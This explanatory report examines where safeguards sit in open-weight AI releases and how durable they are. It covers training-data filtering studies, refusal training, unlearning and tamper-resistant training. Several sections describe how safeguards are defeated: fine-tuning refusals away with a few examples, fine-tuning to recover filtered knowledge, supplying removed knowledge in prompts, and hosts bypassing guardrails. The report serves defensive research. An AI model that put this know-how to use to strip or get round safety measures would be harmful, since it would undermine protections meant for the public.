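# Safety safeguards in open-weight model releases: which components can be restricted

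## What are the parts of a released AI system, and where can a safeguard sit?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, alter it and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the models only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models are less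 than a year behind the best closed ones, so the safeguards released with open weights now apply to very capable systems.

A released AI system has several components that the developer can release or withhold separately: the model's weights, the training data, the code for training and running the model and, in many cases, a hosted service that the developer operates alongside the download. Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use, can sit in any of these components. Some are copied along with the weights, while others stay on a server or are lost when someone copies only the weights file.

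### One question, two routes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but not everyone does. On a hosted service, the question passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model. The user has probably opened an account and accepted terms of use. The service limits how many requests a user can send, which is called rate limiting. It adds a system prompt to the question, containing the provider's instructions for how the model should behave. A filter may then check the question using handwritten rules or a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

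Inference code, the software that runs a trained model, then loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a reply piece by piece. The reply may be a refusal if the developer trained the model to refuse such questions. If it is an answer, a second filter can inspect it before it reaches the user, and the provider can log the exchange and later suspend the account. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models that companies serve through an API include some built-in mechanism, such as input and output filters or automatic rewriting of prompts.

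Now the same person asks a downloaded copy of the model the same question. They get the weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, along with usage code, the software for running the model, which may include default prompts and filters. No provider counts the requests or keeps a log. The system prompt contains whatever the person types there, or nothing. A filter checks the question only if the person has installed one and left it on. François and colleagues describe the available filtering tools as a young field with a lot of duplication and poor compatibility, which makes them harder for a conscientious developer to add. The person is certain to receive only what training left in the weights.

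Running a large model on one's own hardware is expensive. DeepSeek offers its v3 model both through an API and as a download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 a million tokens (word fragments) of input cost at most $0.27 through the API, while a local copy needed eight specialised processors costing at least $256,000 in total, excluding servers. This expense keeps many people on hosted services, but it results from the model's size and was not designed as a safeguard. Smaller models can avoid it. DeepSeek released reduced versions of R1, and the smaller ones run on a personal computer.

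A third common arrangement falls between these two: a company other than the developer downloads the weights and hosts them for its own customers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI planned for this by training the models to distinguish system, developer and user messages, so that the host and the application developer can each set their own guardrails. The card also warns that if a host lets application developers insert their own messages and handles those messages carelessly, the developers may be able to bypass the guardrails. A hosted open-weight model can therefore have every control that a closed one has, but the host decides which ones to apply, and a user who dislikes the decision can look for another host or download the weights.

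### What training leaves in the weights

Neither route involved the training data, which the developer had used months earlier to train the model. In training, a developer feeds a model an enormous number of examples, amounting to trillions of tokens for a large language model. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces base weights.

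A base language model continues whatever text it receives. If its training data covered the chemistry of bleach, a suitably worded prompt will tend to elicit that information, because pre-training does not teach the model to withhold it. A developer who does not want the model to have the knowledge at all has to filter the data before pre-training.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and their judgements become rewards and penalties that adjust the weights to favour the answers people preferred. Refusal training uses these methods to train the model to decline harmful requests. The resulting weights take up the same amount of space as the base weights and contain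 most of the same knowledge. A developer can publish the base weights, the refusal-trained weights or both, and anyone who downloads the base weights gets a model without refusal training.

Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models for the White House, points out that customising a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, whether the purpose is harmful or good. Users can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected, or train the refusals out and share the result. They can also change a model without new data. They can compress it by storing the weights as less precise numbers (quantisation) or by deleting some of them (pruning), and they can merge several models into one. Models made in any of these ways are derivatives, and they may or may not keep the original's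 safeguards intact.

Developers disagree about whether to train refusals into base models before release. Supporters want every copy to have some protection. Opponents say that no single set of values is correct, and that a variety of models represents more of the world's cultures. Others say it depends on the harm, because refusal training helps users who would stumble into dangerous content but does much less against those looking for it.

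### A map of the components

That disagreement comes from an appendix to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which gives the most useful breakdown of the parts of a release. The paper sets out the Columbia Convening framework, which came from a February 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. More than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories, universities and civil society met to work out what "open" should mean for AI.

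The model at the centre of a released AI system is made up of three artefacts, which are datasets, code and weights. *Datasets* include pre-training data, examples for supervised fine-tuning, preference data that records which answers people liked better, and evaluation data. *Code* includes the code for cleaning the data and for training, fine-tuning, evaluating and running the model, as well as the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. *Weights* include base weights, checkpoints saved partway through training, weights adapted to particular tasks, and compressed weights.

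The framework places two more layers around the model. The infrastructure layer sits below it and consists of chips, storage, drivers and software libraries. The product layer sits above it and is the part people interact with. It includes the interface or API, the system prompts, the output settings, and the telemetry that records how people use the system. In the cleaning products example, most of the controls on the hosted route belonged to the product layer, and a person who downloads the weights does not automatically receive any of that layer.

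The framework then separates components from attributes, which are documentation, licensing and safeguards. Each attribute can attach to any component in any layer. A dataset can have a licence, a description of its sources and a filter that removed part of its contents. A set of weights can have a licence, a model card (a short document on intended uses and test results) and refusal training. Separating the two prevents a common confusion between a component and the terms on which people receive it. For example, a licence sets terms for using the weights, but a computer can run them without it.

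Basdevant and colleagues sort the safeguards into three types.

| Type | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Type of release | Staged release | Auditors or expert testers get access before the general public, and what they find can lead to fixes before the next stage |
| Type of release | Gated access | People identify themselves or meet conditions before they can download components or use a research interface |
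| Type of release | Hosted endpoint | A provider runs the model on a server in addition to offering the download |
| User policy | Acceptable use policy | Users agree to limits on what they may do with the model |
| User policy | Reporting and redress | Users and other affected people report misuse and accidents, for example to an incident database |
| Guardrails | Aligned weights | Fine-tuning on examples teaches the model what to answer and what to refuse |
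| Guardrails | Programmable guardrails | Handwritten rules and filters run on top of the model |
| Guardrails | Safeguard models | A guard model checks inputs or outputs against a content policy |
| Guardrails | System prompts | Text added to the user's request states moderation rules |

Of these nine, only the aligned weights are inside the weights file. The other guardrails are software or text that someone has to use alongside the model, and the release types and user policies depend on what people and organisations do. The hosted endpoint is a safeguard only when the host puts controls on it. The framework recommends it mainly as a convenience for developers, who get a fast service and can still customise.

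The list is explicitly incomplete. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), an earlier inventory, adds rate limits, fixed responses to high-risk inputs, watermarks that mark an output as machine-made, and encryption that lets only a key-holder run the weights. The Columbia group also had a different purpose. It explains what people gain from more openness for nearly every component, but rarely explains what a developer would prevent by withholding one. The group regards safety as a property of the whole system more than of the model, but its framework does not cover what happens to each safeguard when somebody separates the parts.

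### What "open" covers

Much of the public argument is about "open-source AI", a phrase people often apply to any model they can download. For most such models, "open-weight" is more accurate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Llama, for which Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence.

Two standards propose definitions of the stronger term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, developers must release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system,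 but not the data itself. The Initiative reasons that researchers do not necessarily go back to the original data when they modify a trained model. The lack of a data requirement was among the main complaints from the open-source community, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025). *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) instead lists 17 components and arranges them in three classes, each of which includes the one before: Open Model (architecture, final weights and basic documents), Open Tooling (which adds the code for training, running and testing) and Open Science (which adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints). It uses "completeness" for how many components a developer releases and "openness" for whether the licences are free of restrictions. A licence that forbids certain uses disqualifies a release from every class, and this is the only reason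 that BLOOM, a language model that a research community of more than a thousand people built in public, does not qualify.

Under both standards, a release whose licence restricts use does not qualify as open source, no matter how many components it includes. A release with a permissive licence may still include very few components.

In May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers approved four labels for AI releases: "Open Source AI with Open Data", "Open Source AI", "Open Weights AI" and "Weights Available AI". The last two both cover weights and the code to run them, and differ only in the licence. "Open Weights" requires an open-source licence, while "Weights Available" covers releases with commercial, geographical or use-case restrictions. Under this scheme, Llama is not an open-weights model. The Open Source Initiative (2026) notes that the ministers went further on training data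 than the 2024 definition, because a developer of "Open Source AI" may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The labels are non-binding, and people still commonly use "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download. This broader sense is more practical for discussing safeguards, since a copied file runs the same way under either kind of licence.

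Solaiman's gradient describes access more than licensing. It has six levels: fully closed; gradual or staged release; hosted access through an interface; access through the cloud or an API; downloadable; and fully open, where every component is public. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over risks. At the middle levels, developers can separately choose whether to gate access. A provider can revoke a gated account on a hosted service, but someone approved to download the weights can send them to others. Solaiman still counts the gate as a barrier, though not a reliable one.

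Unlike the other levels, which describe a state, the staged level describes a process over time. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying the risks as it went, and ended with a downloadable model. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022, first offering a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

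A single scale also doesn't show which components a developer releases, the choice that matters most for safeguards. "Open-source" release, as the phrase is generally used, spans the gradient's two most open levels. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the benefits and risks within that span depend on exactly which components the developer makes public. Two developers who offer a download occupy the same point on the gradient, even if one provides filtered training data and a guard model and the other provides only base weights. The same model can also occupy two points at once. The NTIA gives the example of an open base model that a company customises and sells as a closed product.

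### What it means to restrict a component

"Restricting" a component can mean withholding it, changing its contents, or attaching conditions to its use. People who argue about open models often differ in which of these they mean.

Withholding a component limits who can inspect, reproduce or rebuild it. Solaiman lists training code and configuration settings among the components a developer might withhold to prevent misuse, because others could repurpose them to make a harmful model. But withholding one component doesn't change the others. If a developer trains a model on hazardous material and keeps only the dataset secret, the released weights still reflect that material.

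Altering a component's contents affects everyone who receives it. A developer can filter a dataset before training, train refusals into the weights, or ship usage code with a filter switched on. These changes also restrict legitimate users, such as a person who wants to know how to store bleach safely, and somebody has to decide what to block. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion mostly blocked sexual images and allowed violence and gore, which Solaiman describes as a value judgement, not a technical result.

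Conditions such as a licence, a registration form or an account agreement do not change the component itself. They work when people respect them, or when someone can detect a breach and respond. A hosting provider can monitor its own servers for breaches, but a developer mostly cannot do this once the weights are on thousands of private machines. The NTIA notes that licences with use restrictions can be hard to enforce.

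To understand a claim that "the model has safeguards", a reader needs to know which component holds each safeguard, whether it comes with a copy of the weights, and who can switch it off. The output filter on the hosted chatbot is part of the service, so it isn't included when someone downloads the weights, and only the provider can switch it off. If the same filter is in downloadable usage code, users who download that code get the filter too, but they can delete it. Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects are in every copy, and anyone able to fine-tune a copy can try to undo it. Data filtering is harder to assign to one component. The developer applies it to the dataset, which may never be released, but every copy of the weights lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. No setting restores that knowledge, so a user who wants it must supply it from another source.

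## What does restricting the training data achieve?

"Restricting the training data" can mean withholding the dataset from the public or filtering hazardous material out of it. Withholding the dataset limits who can read it or train another model on it, but only filtering changes what the developer's own model learns.

### Withholding and gating datasets

Most frontier open-weight models already come without their datasets or training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Withholding them does little for safety by itself, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need the data it was trained on.

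Gating is more useful when a dataset gathers hazardous material in one convenient place. The WMDP biology corpus, which requires registration to download, is a mild example. It contains 24,453 research papers on topics close to biological weapons, which researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The papers come from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so the registration requirement restricts access to the selection more than to the papers.

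Selecting the data still took expert work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a detailed public test of data filtering, cites a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and their test questions. Anyone who wants to teach a model what its developer left out needs a collection of this kind, and restricting access makes one harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the documents their filter removed. As with gated weights, an approved person can pass on a copy of gated data, and a data licence depends on people obeying it.

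Keeping training data secret also makes developers' claims about filtering hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mention filtering harmful content, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it evaluated the result.

### How a filtering pipeline works

The *Deep Ignorance* team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They wanted to train a language model that had never learned the kind of biology in the WMDP corpus. A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, which is too many for people to read and would be expensive to check with a large model. The team's pipeline therefore runs a check that takes little compute on every document, then a more careful check on the few that need it.

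1. The team collected labelled examples. The WMDP papers served as hazardous text, and another 66,360 papers on general biology, along with ordinary web pages, served as acceptable text. Since hazardous information doesn't appear only in journals, a language model also rewrote the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles.
2. A second language model picked out specialised terms from the hazardous papers to make a blocklist.
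3. A simple text search looked for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two and passed without further review.
4. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, read the rest and scored how likely each document was to be hazardous. The pipeline removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold.
5. The team made up the lost volume with approved text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

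The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power that training the model took.

A filter can miss hazardous text or remove useful text. A podcast in which a scientist explains a laboratory technique in everyday words might contain no blocklisted terms and go straight into the training set, while a school lesson on how vaccines work might contain several and be removed. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. With a lenient threshold, the two-stage pipeline removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training set. When O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and rejected every document with two or more blocked terms, they removed 8.42%. They chose to err towards removing too much.

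Text that the filter misses may be a more serious problem for larger models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering. Web text also comes in many languages, and a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through. Fixing this could mean retraining the model from scratch.

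### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion were a more selective mixture with extra scientific and instructional material. The models had the same design but differed in how the team filtered their data.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the team used WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, while guessing randomly among the four options would score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them.

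| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers judged separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

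On the second version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on general tests of academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension barely changed. The stricter filter lowered these scores by about half a percentage point on average, and adding the classifier raised them by more than that. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

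Circuit breaking, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, performed about as well as filtering on the same questions. The team then tried to undo each safeguard by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives. Earlier safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within dozens.

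Many companies fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents with no intention of removing a safeguard. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. A safeguard added to a model that already has hazardous knowledge can be undone by accident because the knowledge is still there, whereas a filtered model has much less of it to recover.

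It is unclear how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a person able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle, so a gated dataset could help. But nobody knows how much material, or of what quality, an attacker would need to make a model dangerous. The experiment used published papers as a stand-in for this material, and its models were weak. The team stopped training them once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the original WMDP test, so even that version contained fairly little of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

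Besides removing hazardous papers, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

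### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can answer questions about information it never learned if a person pastes a document containing that information into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Filtering does not remove general reading and reasoning skills, which is why the filtered models kept their scores on the general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, asking every question once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even then, because that method interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker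 who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

This gap matters less if the person can find the right document and read it themselves, because a model that only repeats the contents adds little. The model adds more if the person can't understand the document or combine it with others. The abstract questions don't show how much a filtered model would help in those cases, because they were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

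A filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage for a provider with a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. The provider has no such control over downloaded copies, which users can connect to any data they have.

### Facts and behaviour

Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. Two research groups that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data found that their models, after refusal training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation is that a model must recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies to general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Precise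 scientific facts, however, come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their review, and add that filtering has worked best for whole fields of science and less well for niche topics. They also report that OpenAI researchers found one implementation of filtering for biological hazards ineffective on gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely disclose how much they filtered. They leave open whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example.

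### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise. If an article about growing vegetables hydroponically mentions *E. coli* in a single sentence, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise method that filters individual tokens.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them. They trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

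Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and did less damage to biology ability. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model with placeholders, it would need less than a seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used. For document filtering, it would need around a thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated text describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

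The advantage over unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger systems. The results on tampering are more mixed. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The placeholder version needed 13 times as much text as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training (known as unlearning). The document-filtered version needed only one and a half times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported over its own comparison methods. As the models grew, all of them, including the filtered ones, needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

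Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. A developer may want a model that lacks dangerous knowledge to decline a question instead of inventing an answer. After refusal training on medical questions, the placeholder model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford believe that the placeholder model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is simpler than judging whether a text is toxic. However, their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for two subjects that the filter had removed.

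Both kinds of filter depend on good labels, and Rathi and Radford found that mislabelled tokens weaken the effect considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, if it has enough computing power to make up for the useful material lost. The study used medicine because its models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so these results don't show what would happen with a real hazard.

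### Does the resistance come from the missing knowledge?

The case for filtering assumes that a model is slow to relearn a subject because it doesn't know the subject. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the speed of relearning also depends on how the weights represent the model, which can vary without changing what the model knows.

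A tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how. The input is always 1 or −1, and the task is to return it unchanged, so training should bring *a* × *b* to 1. If *a* is 0, the output is 0 for any input and any value of *b*, so the model can't do the task.

Training changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. For *a*, that amount depends on *b*. If *b* is 1, a training step of size 1 raises *a* to 1 and solves the task immediately. If *b* is 0.1, the same step raises *a* only to 0.1, and the output reaches a hundredth of its correct value. If *b* is 0, neither weight ever changes. All three versions give the same answers before training, so testing those answers cannot show whether or how quickly each version would relearn the task.

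Large models also contain sets of weights that affect the output only through their product. Someone can scale one set up and the other down without changing any answer, but this may change how fast the model learns. Rosati and colleagues express the general point through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. After perfect filtering, the mutual information between the weights and the removed documents is zero. The two-weight model with *b* = 1 also has zero information about its task, yet it recovers in one step. Zero mutual information alone therefore can't guarantee more than one step of resistance. It also doesn't rule out related knowledge, since the model may learn much of what an attacker needs from the documents that remain.

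Rosati and colleagues then tested the actual *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each one for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions and answers, and set aside 100 questions to check whether the learning carried over. They repeated each run three times with the training questions in a different order. The table gives average final scores and the median number of steps.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, questions kept aside |
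|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's apparent resistance and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one had been. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

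The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. On held-out questions, which are better evidence of knowledge than questions the model has just practised, rescaling narrowed the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6. With 100 questions and three runs, the remaining 6 points could be chance or a real effect of filtering. The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn slower, but did not try to make the unfiltered one learn faster. An attacker would want the fastest version of each, and if rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model's learning, the gap would widen again.

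The attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers for 10,000 steps and tested with questions they had screened for shortcuts. Rosati and colleagues trained and tested on the unscreened questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the test works. They used the plainest form of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, and note that other forms would need their own analysis.

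The theoretical argument is stronger than the experiment. It shows that clean training data doesn't prove a model will resist tampering, and that the number of steps an attack takes applies only to that attack on that version of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* had anticipated part of this, warning that other attacks would probably recover more than the ones its team tried. Rosati and colleagues accept later in their paper that filtering can still slow an attacker down. Neither paper measures how a filtered and an unfiltered model compare when the attacker makes a serious effort to find the fastest attack on each.

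### Two released models

The evidence so far comes from models that researchers built for experiments. Evo 2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are models that people use, and their developers excluded hazardous material from the training data in very different ways.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Later that year, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and that the model's internal representations already held some relevant information from other sequences. Viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms that remained in the data, so a model trained on those organisms already has much of the background it needs to learn about viruses. Casper and colleagues cite Wei and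 colleagues' results as their evidence that filtering niche science topics does not produce a durable safeguard.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced the problem of entangled abilities with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two late stages of training, first further general training and then reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

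Unusually, Moonshot also published a comparison with a version trained without the data cuts. The company's own test measures whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

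The comparison is weaker evidence about filtering from the start of training, as *Deep Ignorance* did. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, so whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training was already in the weights when Moonshot began its cuts. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. And the test gives the model the program's source code and a short hint, so, as with the biology abstracts, the model can use the prompt to work out some of what it hasn't memorised.

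Moonshot said it wanted to avoid advancing the capabilities of freely available models, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models. AISI tested the model independently after the weights were released. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. However, neither model completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

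AISI got this result without tampering with the weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the model refused none of its hacking tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro has little reason to restore the data that Moonshot removed, because the model can already do so much without it.

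## Can the weights themselves carry a restriction?

Data filtering happens before the weights exist. After training, a developer can still choose which weights to publish and alter them before release. Every copy includes any restriction built into the weights, but other people can alter their copies too, so the question is how long the restriction lasts.

### Choosing which weights to publish

Releasing refusal-trained weights instead of base weights matters most for ordinary users, who then get the refusals by default. Withholding the base weights takes away the easiest way around the refusals, but people can still remove them by fine-tuning.

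A developer can also publish a small version of a model and hold back the largest, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2. This is a blunter restriction because a small model is less capable overall, which limits the harm it can do but also its usefulness to legitimate users.

A developer can also publish most of the network and keep some of its layers on a server, an arrangement called split deployment. The user's computer does part of the calculation and the server does the rest, so the developer can monitor use and cut it off. This slows a language model down, because it generates one token at a time and each token requires another exchange with the server.

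Casper and colleagues found little research on how well split deployment keeps the withheld layers secret. Most work on split deployment aims to run large models on small devices or to hide users' inputs from the developer. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion of a small model, but nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to make reconstruction expensive. Casper and colleagues don't count split deployment as an open-weight release, since users can't run the model independently. They see it as a possible intermediate stage in which a developer watches how people use a model before deciding whether to publish the remaining layers.

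### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of the relevant knowledge in its weights. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises evidence that this change is shallow. It mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where the model starts to refuse or answer, and it depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons. In studies the paper cites, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples was enough to make models comply.

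This evidence comes from particular models and attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against concluding from it that post-training changes only a model's style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. But the narrower finding that refusals are easy to remove is enough to make them a weak safeguard in a downloadable model.

Developers can try to train refusals that are harder to remove. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this at the AI company Reflection, using harmless questions about invented films. They trained some models to keep refusing under one kind of direct edit to the weights. These models kept at least 89% of their refusals under that kind of edit, while models with ordinary refusal training kept none. Fine-tuning overcame the refusals in both groups by the first checkpoint, after eight steps. The groups may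 have differed earlier, but a safeguard that lasts fewer than eight steps is of little practical use.

Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most people who want a model without refusals can therefore download one instead of training it themselves.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

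Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a safeguard in place when someone later changes the weights. Proud and Fram combine the two aims in a formal objective. In simplified form, with θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, it requires that

*U*(θ₀) − *U*(θ) ≤ ε, and

*H*(*a*(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack *a* that costs no more than *B*.

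*U* is the model's score on abilities it should keep, and the edit may lower it by no more than a small amount, ε. *H* is its score on the hazardous ability, which must stay at or below a threshold, τ, after any attack within the budget *B*. The objective includes a budget because someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The full version also requires *H* to stay low however a tester formats the questions.

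A standard unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), dates from 2024. Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, the text's internal representation. RMU adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

(distance of hazardous text from a random target)² + α × (distance of ordinary text from its original representation)²

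Moving the model's representation of hazardous text closer to the random target makes that representation meaningless. Keeping the representation of ordinary text close to the original protects the model's other abilities, and α sets the balance between these two goals.

Other methods from the same period aimed more directly at durability. Representation noising pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random noise. Another, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them.

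Researchers usually measure durability by how many steps of fine-tuning it takes to restore the hazardous ability. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training and unlearning consistently failed within dozens of steps. The best methods lasted several hundred steps when people other than their developers tested them. Developers often report that their own methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. One reason for the gap is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and a model that withstands those can fail against others.

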